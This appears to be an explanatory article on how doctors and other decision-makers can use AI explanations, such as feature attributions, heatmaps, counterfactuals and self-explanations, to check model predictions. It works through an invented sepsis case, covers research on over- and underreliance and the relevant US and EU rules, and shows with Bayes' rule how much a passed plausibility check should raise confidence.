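# Using AI explanations to check model predictions in high-stakes decisions

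## Predictions, explanations and the person who decides

Hospitals, banks and public agencies use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past records, to make predictions about individual people. A model may estimate the chance that a patient is developing an infection, a borrower will default, or a benefit claim is fraudulent. Often a doctor, loan officer or caseworker reads the prediction and then decides what to do. That person usually cannot follow the model's calculation, which may involve thousands or billions of learned numbers.

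An explanation is information presented with a prediction and intended to show why the model made it. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bacterial blood infections, used rules written by hand. It could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, so its explanation was a record of the computation. A modern neural network has no such rules to list, so developers add a second procedure that produces an explanation alongside the prediction. Methods of this kind make up much of the field called explainable AI.

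One hope behind AI explanations is that the person who decides can use them to catch the model's mistakes. She does a plausibility check, comparing the explanation with what she knows of her field, and accepts or rejects the prediction accordingly.

In an invented case, a hospital runs a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. A man of 78 has a blood lactate of 4.0 millimoles per litre, about twice the upper limit of normal. Lactate often rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The model estimates his risk at 0.50. The hospital has set the alert threshold at 0.40, so the doctor on duty sees a warning, the risk estimate, and a panel that lists high lactate and advanced age as the reasons. She has a few minutes to decide whether to start antibiotics. The simplest version of the model uses only those two inputs.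 If its scores match observed frequencies, about half of patients who score 0.50 turn out to have sepsis.

### Kinds of explanation

The panel is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the two best-known methods, bases these numbers on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the risk score.

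The model's predicted risk is 0.10 with neither lactate nor age known, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with age alone, and 0.50 with both. The amount lactate adds depends on whether age is already included, so the method averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding them.

| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
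| Age first, then lactate | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Lactate gets 0.25 and age gets 0.15, which add up to the 0.40 rise from 0.10 to 0.50. The shares always add up to the total change, for any model, and that is much of the method's appeal. But the averaging hides how the two factors interact. On their own, lactate adds 0.20 and age adds 0.10, which makes 0.30. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the two occur together, and the method gives half of it to each. A doctor who reads "lactate +0.25, age +0.15" cannot tell that the model treats high lactate in an old patient as worse than their separate effects added together.

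For a model with n inputs, one input's share is a weighted sum of the changes in risk when that input is added to each set S of the other inputs. The weight is |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where |S| is the number of inputs in S. With two inputs, both weights are one half, as in the table. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample or uses shortcuts that fit a particular type of model.

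Most trained models cannot run with an input missing, so when an input is "not known", the software typically fills the gap with values from a reference group of other patients and averages the results. The 0.10 is therefore roughly the average risk in that group. Every number in the panel is relative to that average, so it depends on which group is chosen. If the hospital used intensive-care patients as the reference, and the model's average risk for them was 0.35, the contributions of lactate and age would add up to only 0.15, even though the patient and the model were the same.

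LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the other well-known method, dates from 2016 and uses a surrogate, a simple formula that approximates the model for cases close to the one being explained. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results and shows the coefficients. Suppose the only copies are the four in the example, and the software gives full weight to the intact record, half to a record with one input withheld and a quarter to the record with both withheld. The best fit by least squares then gives lactate 0.27 and age 0.17. These numbers differ from the first method's for the same prediction, although both methods are working correctly. The formula returns 0.49 for the actual patient, slightly below the model's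 0.50, because a plain sum cannot reproduce the joint effect of the two inputs.

Single pixels mean little to someone reading an X-ray or scan, so the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the model's output. It can be computed by blanking out one patch at a time and recording how far the score falls, or by measuring how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel. If the hospital's model also analysed chest X-rays, the heatmap might highlight the lower right lung. The doctor would then know where to look, but not which feature of that region affected the output, since the shadow of a pneumonia and the edge of a drainage tube can appear in the same spot.

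A different approach is to show the doctor a similar past case. The software represents each patient as a list of numbers, often taken from inside the model, and retrieves the stored patients whose numbers are closest to the new patient's. The doctor might see a man of 75 with a lactate of 3.8 whose blood cultures later grew bacteria. The doctor then knows what happened to an actual patient, which the model's score does not include. How useful this is depends on how the software measures closeness, and on whether it shows several close matches or just the one that agrees with the alert.

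A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the result. For example, there would have been no alert if the patient's lactate had been 2.9 instead of 4.0. The software searches for an altered record that falls on the other side of the threshold and differs as little as possible from the real one. Several records may qualify, and designers can rule out changes that make no sense, such as making the patient younger. A refused borrower can also use a counterfactual as advice, while a doctor mainly learns from it how close the case is to the threshold.

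Finally, the explanation may be prose from a language model, produced in one of two ways. In the first, software passes the attribution numbers to a language model, which turns them into a sentence. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this translation can leave out or invent causal claims. In the second, the language model makes the prediction itself and also writes its reasons, before or after the answer. This written rationale is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations are attractive partly because they come with the answer and anyone can read them, whereas Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the computation attributions require limits their use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But there is serious doubt about whether a self-explanation reports the true grounds of the answer.

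### Terms for the explanation and for its user

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, or how well it agrees with human reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's prediction. The sepsis panel is plausible to the doctor because it lists high lactate and old age, the reasons she would have given herself. Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis in technical language that may convince a lay person while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. They therefore object to studies that collect ratings without regard to the raters' expertise.

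Faithfulness does not depend on the reader. Suppose the sepsis model also used the hour at which staff ordered the blood test, and this input accounted for most of the increase in the score, since an order at three in the morning often means that a nurse was worried. A panel showing only lactate and age would be as plausible as before, but unfaithful. Adding the hour would make the panel faithful, though the doctor might well find it strange. Faithfulness also does not make a prediction correct, because an explanation can accurately report how the model reached a wrong answer.

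Trust is the user's attitude toward the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the user's decision follows the model, and they measure it from what the user does. A doctor who rates the sepsis model six out of seven for dependability is reporting trust. If she would have waited but orders antibiotics after seeing the alert, she is showing reliance. Trust and reliance can diverge, as later experiments show.

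Overreliance is following a prediction that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting a prediction that is right. Both definitions require a prediction that can be right or wrong, which a score of 0.50 for a single patient cannot be. The alert can serve as the prediction instead, because it is right if the patient has sepsis and wrong if not.

Suppose a doctor receives a hundred alerts, each with a score of 0.50, and fifty of them are right. If she follows them all, she overrelies fifty times and never underrelies. If she instead ignores every fifth alert, regardless of the patient, she can expect to follow forty right alerts and forty wrong ones. Her overreliance drops from fifty cases to forty, but she now rejects ten right alerts and still makes fifty correct decisions, because she is no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones. If she could tell them apart well enough to follow forty-five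 of the right alerts and only ten of the wrong ones, she would make eighty-five correct decisions. Discriminability is how well a user separates right predictions from wrong ones, apart from any general readiness to accept them. Trust calibration means matching trust and reliance to how likely the prediction is to be right.

Overreliance and underreliance are defined by how the case turned out, so these labels can be unfair to the person who made the decision. For example, giving antibiotics to patients with a 50% chance of sepsis may be sound policy, even though half of them do not need the drugs.

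### Three claims to check

When the doctor studies the panel she may be trying to check any of three claims, and each calls for different evidence.

She may want to know whether the inputs are right. Perhaps the lactate of 4.0 belongs to the patient in the next bed, or the tube stood too long before analysis, which can raise the value. The laboratory record or a second sample will settle this. The explanation helps her choose what to check first, and since it attributes 0.25 of the rise to lactate, she would start there.

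A clinician may want to know whether the model used sensible grounds for its prediction. She needs a faithful explanation, since otherwise she is judging grounds the model did not use. She also needs enough medical knowledge to recognise sensible grounds. A plausibility check is best suited to testing whether the model's grounds were sensible.

Or she may want to know whether the prediction is true, that is, whether this man has sepsis. Most of the evidence for that comes from examining him, from his blood cultures, and from how his condition changes over the next few hours.

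Any of the three can fail while the others hold. The laboratory may have swapped the tubes, but the man may still be septic. A harder case for the plausibility check is one where the inputs are correct and the grounds are sensible, but the man does not have sepsis. The model's own figure implies that about half of patients like him do not have it. Studying the panel more closely cannot reduce that uncertainty much, because the panel uses the same two inputs as the score.

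Some explanations help a user confirm independently that a prediction is right. The degree to which an explanation does this is its verifiability. A rationale that points to a positive blood culture in the notes is quite verifiable, because the doctor can check the notes. So is a fraud alert that shows two claims for the same invoice. "Lactate +0.25" is barely verifiable, because the doctor can confirm the lactate level but can't confirm from it that the patient has sepsis.

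### Who expects the user to check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, provided that the software is intended to let users check its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2026, clarifies which software qualifies. Under one of the statutory criteria, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software's purpose must include enabling the health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient. Failing this criterion does not make software unlawful, but the software loses the exemption and the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation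 Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the criterion, the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These are mostly facts about the software as a whole. They would help the doctor judge whether the sepsis model suits patients like hers, but would do little to explain why this man scored 0.50. Such a model may not qualify for the exemption anyway, because doctors have little time to act on sepsis and the FDA, the National Law Review reports, will also consider how time-critical the decision is and how far the software automates it.

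The European Union's 2024 AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and, "where applicable", its capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not address whether interpretation tools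 reduce this overreliance.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the person affected by a deployer's decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes employment, education and credit scoring, and it excludes critical infrastructure. A borrower who was refused credit could invoke the right, but the man with the high lactate could not if the sepsis model counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

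Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. These products include medical devices (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

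It is less clear whether anyone can enforce the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The European Parliament and Council kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 for this article, so, read literally, the right already exists. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify the uses in Annex III as high-risk start to apply only in December 2027.

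## Checking an explanation against domain experience

The doctor checking the sepsis panel first reads that lactate raised the score by 0.25 and age by 0.15. She then confirms both values. The patient's laboratory record shows a lactate of 4.0, and his date of birth makes him 78. She can do this in a minute without judging the model.

Next she compares the reasons with what she knows of medicine. The direction of each effect is easy to judge, since high lactate and old age should both raise the risk of sepsis, and she would stop if the panel showed either one lowering it. Weight is much harder to judge, because no textbook gives how much lactate should contribute to a risk score. The numbers also depend on choices she didn't make, such as the attribution method and the reference group. She can reasonably object if lactate counts for less than the man's postcode, but she has no grounds for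 saying that 0.25 should have been 0.20.

Then she looks for what is missing. Before estimating his risk of sepsis, she would want to know his temperature and blood pressure, whether he is confused, and where an infection might have started. None of this is on the panel. A factor may be absent because the model never receives it, because it made little difference for this patient, or because the software displays only the largest contributions. The reason affects whether she should adjust her estimate. The simple sepsis model never receives blood pressure, so a low reading is new information and should raise her own estimate above 0.50. If the model had used blood pressure, the score would already reflect the low reading, and raising her estimate for it would count it twice.

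Finally, the doctor accepts the alert, rejects it or investigates. Investigating is usually the best response to an odd explanation, because the oddity can have several causes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, cites Gilpin and colleagues, who note that an unreasonable explanation may reflect a fault in the model or in the explanation method. The model may also be relying on a real pattern that the doctor doesn't know. Sepsis leaves little time to find out, so she may have to take blood cultures, start antibiotics, and stop them in a day or two if the results suggest another diagnosis.

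### What each kind of explanation lets the user check

The steps change with the kind of explanation, and so does what remains uncertain once the explanation has passed.

| Explanation | What the user can check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Are the listed values right, and do they move the score in the expected direction? | Does something the model never received change the picture? |
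| Heatmap | Is the coloured region one that a specialist would examine? | What in that region affected the score? |
| Similar past case | Does the earlier patient resemble this one in the ways that matter? | Will this patient turn out the same way? |
| Counterfactual | Could a measurement error account for the alert? | If the measurement is right, is the alert right? |
| Self-explanation | Are the stated facts in the record, and do they support the answer? | Did those facts produce the answer? |

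A heatmap shows only a location, which leaves the user to infer what the model detected there. A doctor who sees colour over the lower right lung, and a shadow in the same place, will probably conclude that the model detected pneumonia. She may then count the heatmap as a second opinion in favour of pneumonia, even though she supplied that diagnosis herself.

She can be more exact with a counterfactual. The alert would have disappeared at a lactate of 2.9, so a faulty sample explains the alert only if the reading was at least 1.1 too high. She can judge whether a tube that stood too long could cause an error that large. If it could not, the counterfactual doesn't help her any further in deciding whether the man has sepsis.

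Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that decision-makers evaluate a model's self-explanation as an argument rather than read it as an account of how the model works. For example, a language model might set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with the first proposal. The risk depends largely on whether the doctor can check the claims. A positive blood culture that she can confirm in the notes is good evidence whether or not it influenced the model. But she can't look up a claim that the overall picture suggests infection, so an unfaithful account could easily mislead her.

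### Four outcomes for one alert

Suppose the laboratory swapped two labels. The doctor checks lactate first because it contributed most to the alert, and finds that the sample came from the man in the next bed. A fresh sample from her own patient shows a lactate of 1.2, and the alert disappears. The check succeeded because she used the panel to find the one wrong entry in the record. She still has to examine her patient, since he could be septic without an alert.

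Suppose the lactate is his and the value is correct, but he had a convulsive seizure half an hour before the blood test. Muscles release lactate during a convulsion, and the level usually falls again within an hour or two. The panel is still plausible, but he does not have sepsis. Only the search for a missing factor can catch this error, and only if somebody saw the seizure and told her. A second lactate two hours later would help, because a rapid fall fits a seizure better than an untreated infection. A model that uses only lactate and age will produce a plausible panel for nearly every alert, including the half of these alerts that are false.

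The other two outcomes involve the version of the model that also uses the hour when staff ordered the blood test. The panel now shows test ordered at 3 a.m. (+0.20), lactate (+0.12) and age (+0.08). No doctor would give the time of day as her main reason for suspecting sepsis, so she may be inclined to dismiss the alert. But the man does have sepsis, and a nurse ordered the test because he had become confused and was breathing fast. If the doctor dismisses the alert, she underrelies on the model, because its prediction is right even though the explanation is odd.

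In the last case the panel is identical, but the ward has just moved routine blood tests to 3 a.m. for every patient. Nobody was worried about this man, and he does not have sepsis. The explanation is odd and the prediction is wrong, so the doctor is right to distrust the prediction.

She can distinguish these last two cases by asking the nurse why the test was done at that hour. The panel can't settle the question, but it is useful because it prompts her to ask. Once she has the answer, she should give the hour no more weight. If the nurse was worried, the doctor now knows why, and that is better evidence than the hour of the test. A related problem occurs if the doctor ordered the test herself because she suspected sepsis, since the higher score then partly reflects her own suspicion.

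### How professionals check

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The clinicians described first understanding a prediction and then rationalising it, or fitting it to their own clinical reasoning. They most wanted to see the variables behind a prediction when it disagreed with their own judgement. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. One senior emergency clinician said that an unexplained discrepancy between the model and the clinical protocol would make staff nervous.

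The clinicians were less enthusiastic about other kinds of explanation. Similar patients seemed useful for working out a diagnosis but not in an emergency, and they pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different courses. Tonekaboni and colleagues judged that counterfactuals would add to the mental load in intensive care without informing anyone. Most of the ten clinicians already knew something about machine learning, and none had a real prediction to check, so the interviews are better evidence of what clinicians want from explanations than of how they use them.

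*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) studied how five Danish psychologists responded to a model's predictions. The setting was an online clinic whose staff screen people applying for therapy. The model uses questionnaire answers and background facts to estimate whether treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia would suit an applicant best. The psychologists thought aloud as they worked through four invented applicants. The screen showed the probability of each treatment, with its uncertainty, and then two charts of the factors for and against a prediction.

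One of these applicants was afraid of bridges and heights. His total score was low on every questionnaire, and since the psychologists normally went by the totals, they found him hard to place. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and the explanation attributed this mainly to a single answer, in which he said he had a phobia. Several of the psychologists had missed that answer. As with the swapped laboratory labels, the explanation helped by directing them to an entry in the record that they could read for themselves.

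One missing factor was the text in which applicants describe their problems in their own words, which the model does not receive. All five psychologists considered this a serious limitation. One said that they got most of their information from the free text, and another said that an application can look like clear depression on the scores but turn out, on reading, to be unsuitable for the clinic. The psychologists were also wary when the reasons included a background fact and they could not think of a causal explanation for it. They would therefore let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not turn anyone away.

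Professionals often have to judge AI predictions without an explanation. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently worked the results into their final judgements. They had developed ways of examining a result by relating what the tool had marked to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments had not developed such practices, and the tools contributed little to their decisions.

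In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers who use a risk score to help screen reports of child maltreatment. The workers decided how seriously to take the score using what they knew about a family from the call and the case history, much of which the model lacked. They also noticed that the model estimated the chance of a child's removal from home over the following two years, while they were trying to judge whether the child needed help now. A list of the factors behind the score would not reveal this mismatch, because every factor could be a sensible predictor of removal. Users therefore need to know what a model predicts before they can judge whether the factors in an explanation make sense.

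### Why people override a prediction

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to talk through their decisions as they made them. Half guessed from census data whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Most worked or studied in computing, so they relied on general knowledge where a doctor would rely on training. They judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with a model's prediction, half of them with feature attributions and half with two similar past cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on ten.

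The participants drew on three kinds of intuition when they overrode the model. The first was about the outcome. One participant overrode a prediction about a truck driver because he believed that hauling private goods paid well, and someone this sure of the answer might never look at the explanation. The second was about features. Participants thought a factor was irrelevant, had the wrong weight, or meant something different in combination with others. One remarked that the gap between an associate's and a bachelor's degree matters more at some ages than at others. The third was about the limits of AI. Participants lost confidence in a prediction when the model had been wrong about both similar cases, when the attributions supported both outcomes about equally, or when gender carried a lot of weight.

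Each of these can lead a person to override a correct prediction. Across the two tasks, participants made 95 decisions with feature attributions in which their first answer and the model's prediction were both right. In six of these, the participant switched to the wrong answer, usually over a detail such as the exact weight of one factor, as in the disagreement over 0.25 and 0.20. No participant did so in the 88 comparable decisions made with similar cases instead of attributions.

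The opposite failure was more common. In 31 decisions with feature attributions, the participant had answered correctly alone and the model was wrong. In 18 of these, the participant gave up the right answer. Some said they had no strong view and deferred to the model. Others agreed with the explanation after looking at only a few of its factors. In the biography task, four participants disagreed with the explanation, in some cases finding the highlighted words meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway, which is harder to excuse.

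With similar cases, participants were right about 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with 61% and 64% with feature attributions. The model alone was right 62.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that the sample is small and the numbers exploratory. The comparison also favours similar cases because each came with its true outcome. Participants could therefore see when the model had been wrong about a similar person, which feature attributions don't show.

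Experience probably affects how readily people override a model's predictions. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced child welfare caseworkers followed risk scores more closely, while senior workers tended to do more screening of their own.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Plausibility checks are especially prone to it because users judge the explanation against their own beliefs. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will accept high lactate as a good reason for the model to predict it. If she and the model are wrong about the patient for the same reason, the explanation will pass her check.

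One of the Danish psychologists had come to trust the model more from repeatedly agreeing with it, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues caution that early agreement may speed up reliance and lead to confirmation bias. Agreement was also weaker evidence in this clinic because of how the developers had trained the model. They used 1,068 past applicants, and the correct answer for each was the treatment that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen. When the model agrees with a psychologist there, it is largely reproducing her colleagues' habits. Any mistake that the whole team makes will be in the model too, along with a familiar-looking explanation for it.

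People can also adjust their standard to fit the explanation. In the biography task, a participant saw the prediction "professor" explained by highlighted medical words. The participant first thought this was wrong, then reasoned that the person might be a professor of medicine and accepted both the explanation and the prediction. That inference was reasonable, but people can find a similar justification for almost any explanation, and they are more likely to look for one when they already like the answer. Participants in the same study who had a strong view that matched the prediction decided faster and sometimes skipped the explanation. Mistakes that a user and a model share are therefore likely to get the least scrutiny.

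### How good a standard is experience?

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of domain experience exposing a dangerous rule in a model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and one of them lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent such patients home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

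The researchers also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided against using it on patients. It had learned from the same records, and they couldn't see what other patterns like this it contained. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that displays the effect of each factor as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, but experts could now see it and remove it.

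The asthma rule shows that domain knowledge can catch an error that accuracy figures miss, since the rule fitted the records. It is weaker evidence that end users would catch such errors. Experts read the whole model's rules before any hospital used it, and they had time to work out where the rule came from. A doctor on duty sees one patient's panel. She would notice that "asthma, −0.04" has the wrong sign only if her patient had asthma and the software displayed so small a number.

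Domain experience is a less reliable check when an explanation cites the time of a blood test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient survived, regardless of the result. In 118 of the 174 tests for which they compared timing with results, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A doctor who rejected every prediction that relied on the time of a test would often be discarding useful information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) states more generally that a model's true mechanism need not be plausible or match existing human knowledge.

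In both cases, the model learned from traces that staff's actions left in the records. Both factors would surprise an experienced doctor, so surprise alone can't show which one is misleading. The difference is whether the pattern would still hold once the hospital acted on it. Sending asthmatic patients home would remove the intensive care behind their low risk, whereas giving antibiotics to a man whose nurse was worried at 3 a.m. would not make the nurse's worry less informative. So when a factor looks odd, the doctor should ask what produced the association and whether it still holds for the patient and the decision in front of her. This requires knowledge of both disease and how the hospital runs, which an experienced clinician often has.

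### Should developers aim for plausible explanations?

Developers also use plausibility to score explanation methods. A common procedure is to have specialists outline the tumour on a scan and then measure how much of a heatmap falls inside the outline. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) report that of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria reviewed. They argue that developers should stop using plausibility to score explanation methods.

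They argue that an explanation should report how the model reached its prediction. A specialist may reach the same conclusion by another route, so comparing the explanation with her reasons doesn't show whether it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described an extreme case in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). A developer can train a separate text generator on human-written explanations, and it will produce convincing reasons that may have nothing to do with the model's decision.

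Jin and colleagues' objection applies even to reasonably faithful explanations. Suppose a developer keeps the same model but switches to an explanation method whose heatmaps specialists find more plausible. The model makes the same mistakes, but more of them now come with a convincing heatmap. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. They compared sixteen heatmap methods on brain-tumour scans and found that methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations. This result is almost guaranteed, because the only exception would be a method whose heatmaps were more plausible for correct predictions but not for wrong ones.

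They then prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, a person and a model together cannot do better than the better of the two alone. Suppose that people are more likely to accept a prediction when its explanation is plausible. A model is right in 80% of cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 70%. She accepts 80% of the model's predictions and uses her own judgement for the rest. If her acceptance is unrelated to whether the model is right, the pair is right in 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 78% of cases. This is a weighted average of 80% and 70%, so it cannot exceed 80% at any acceptance rate. Now suppose that the explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong, so she accepts 90% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. The pair is then right in 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 86% of cases. She still accepts 80% of predictions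 overall, so the improvement comes entirely from the difference in plausibility. This calculation assumes that she is as accurate as usual on the cases where she rejects the model, which is optimistic because those cases may be hard for everyone.

Some evidence supports the premise that people accept a prediction more often when its explanation seems plausible. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain tumours as high or low grade, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a heatmap. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 when the surgeon's final grade agreed with the model's and 3.8 when it did not. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that plausible heatmaps lead doctors to agree with the model. They adjusted for how easy each scan was, but the ratings can't rule out confirmation bias, because surgeons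 who had already reached the same grade as the model may have rated its heatmap higher for that reason.

Other researchers still consider plausibility necessary for a good explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it because explanations that match human expectations are easier to accept and interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation. Jin and colleagues give a good counterexample to this stronger claim. A model labels a photograph as a bee, and a captioned heatmap shows that it relied on the flower. Like the asthma rule, this explanation is easy to understand, and its implausibility is what the viewer needs to know.

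Users can still check a single prediction by judging how plausible its explanation is, even though developers should not select explanation methods for plausibility. The check in fact depends on developers avoiding such selection, because it removes the odd-looking explanations that could have shown a user something was wrong. If every explanation looked sensible, her check would never reject a prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), Jin, Li and Hamarneh themselves had listed this check, used to verify decisions and find errors, among the main purposes of explanation in critical tasks. They still allow it, provided that plausible explanations accompany right predictions more often than wrong ones.

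Their own measurements suggest that this condition holds weakly at best. Across sixteen heatmap methods on brain-tumour scans, the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the probability that the model gave to the true grade was only about 0.3 to 0.4. On two imaging tasks, they found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. A hospital that expects its doctors to catch errors this way should first measure the link for its own model and explanation method.

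## How much a passed check should raise confidence

A hospital can calculate how much a passed check should raise a doctor's confidence if it has measured how often explanations look plausible for right predictions and for wrong ones. In an invented example, a model reads chest X-rays to predict whether the patient has pneumonia, and it is right 85% of the time. A heatmap accompanies each prediction, and the doctor passes it if it marks the regions she would have examined herself. She passes 80% of heatmaps when the prediction is right and 60% when it is wrong.

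Of every 1,000 predictions, 850 are right, and 680 of those pass her check. The other 150 are wrong, and 90 of them pass. Of the 770 predictions that pass, 680 are right, so a pass raises her confidence from 85% to 88%. Of the 230 that fail, 170 are right, so a fail lowers her confidence from 85% to 74%.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the model's accuracy, a the pass rate for right predictions and b the pass rate for wrong ones, then

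P(right | pass) = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

P(right | fail) = p·(1 − a) / [p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·(1 − b)]

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the prediction is right by a/b, which here is 0.80/0.60, or 1.33. If a and b are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the doctor learns nothing from a pass, even if 95% of heatmaps pass. A pass is evidence for a prediction only if explanations look plausible more often when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. If the doctor passed 60% of heatmaps for right predictions and 80% for wrong ones, a pass should lower her confidence to 0.81. This could happen if the model made most of its mistakes on X-rays that look like textbook cases.

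A check that better separates right predictions from wrong ones would change her confidence more. Suppose she still passes 80% of heatmaps for right predictions but only 20% for wrong ones. A pass would then raise her confidence to 0.96, and a fail would lower it to 0.59.

Confidence after a check also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. The sepsis alerts were right half the time, so pass rates of 0.80 for correct alerts and 0.60 for wrong ones would move confidence from 0.50 to 0.57 after a pass and to 0.33 after a fail. But the simple sepsis model listed lactate and age for nearly every alert, so both of its pass rates would be close to 1 and a pass would barely raise confidence.

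### Which pass rates to use

A hospital needs a large enough sample of wrong predictions to estimate b, the pass rate among them. If b is measured at 0.60 from 150 wrong predictions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which puts confidence after a pass between 0.87 and 0.90. With only 15, the margin is about 25 points, and the hospital could not tell whether a pass raises confidence at all.

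The pass rates also depend on what the doctor knows before she checks. If she has already read the X-ray and found pneumonia in the right lung, she will probably pass any heatmap that marks the right lung. Among cases where she already agrees with the model, she might pass 95% of the heatmaps when the model is right and 90% when it is wrong, so a pass would raise the odds that it is right by less than 6%. Her agreement with the model is itself evidence, but if she then gives the pass the weight it has on average across all cases, she counts her own opinion twice.

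When someone checks an explanation, what they look for can matter more than how strict they are. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) found that language models tended to write explanations that fitted their answers but could misstate the text they were supposed to draw on. A reader who checked only whether the explanation fitted the answer would pass most of them. The paper also found that the explanations were still useful for calibration, meaning estimating how likely an answer was to be right. Checking the stated facts against the record therefore looks more promising than checking whether the reasoning is consistent.

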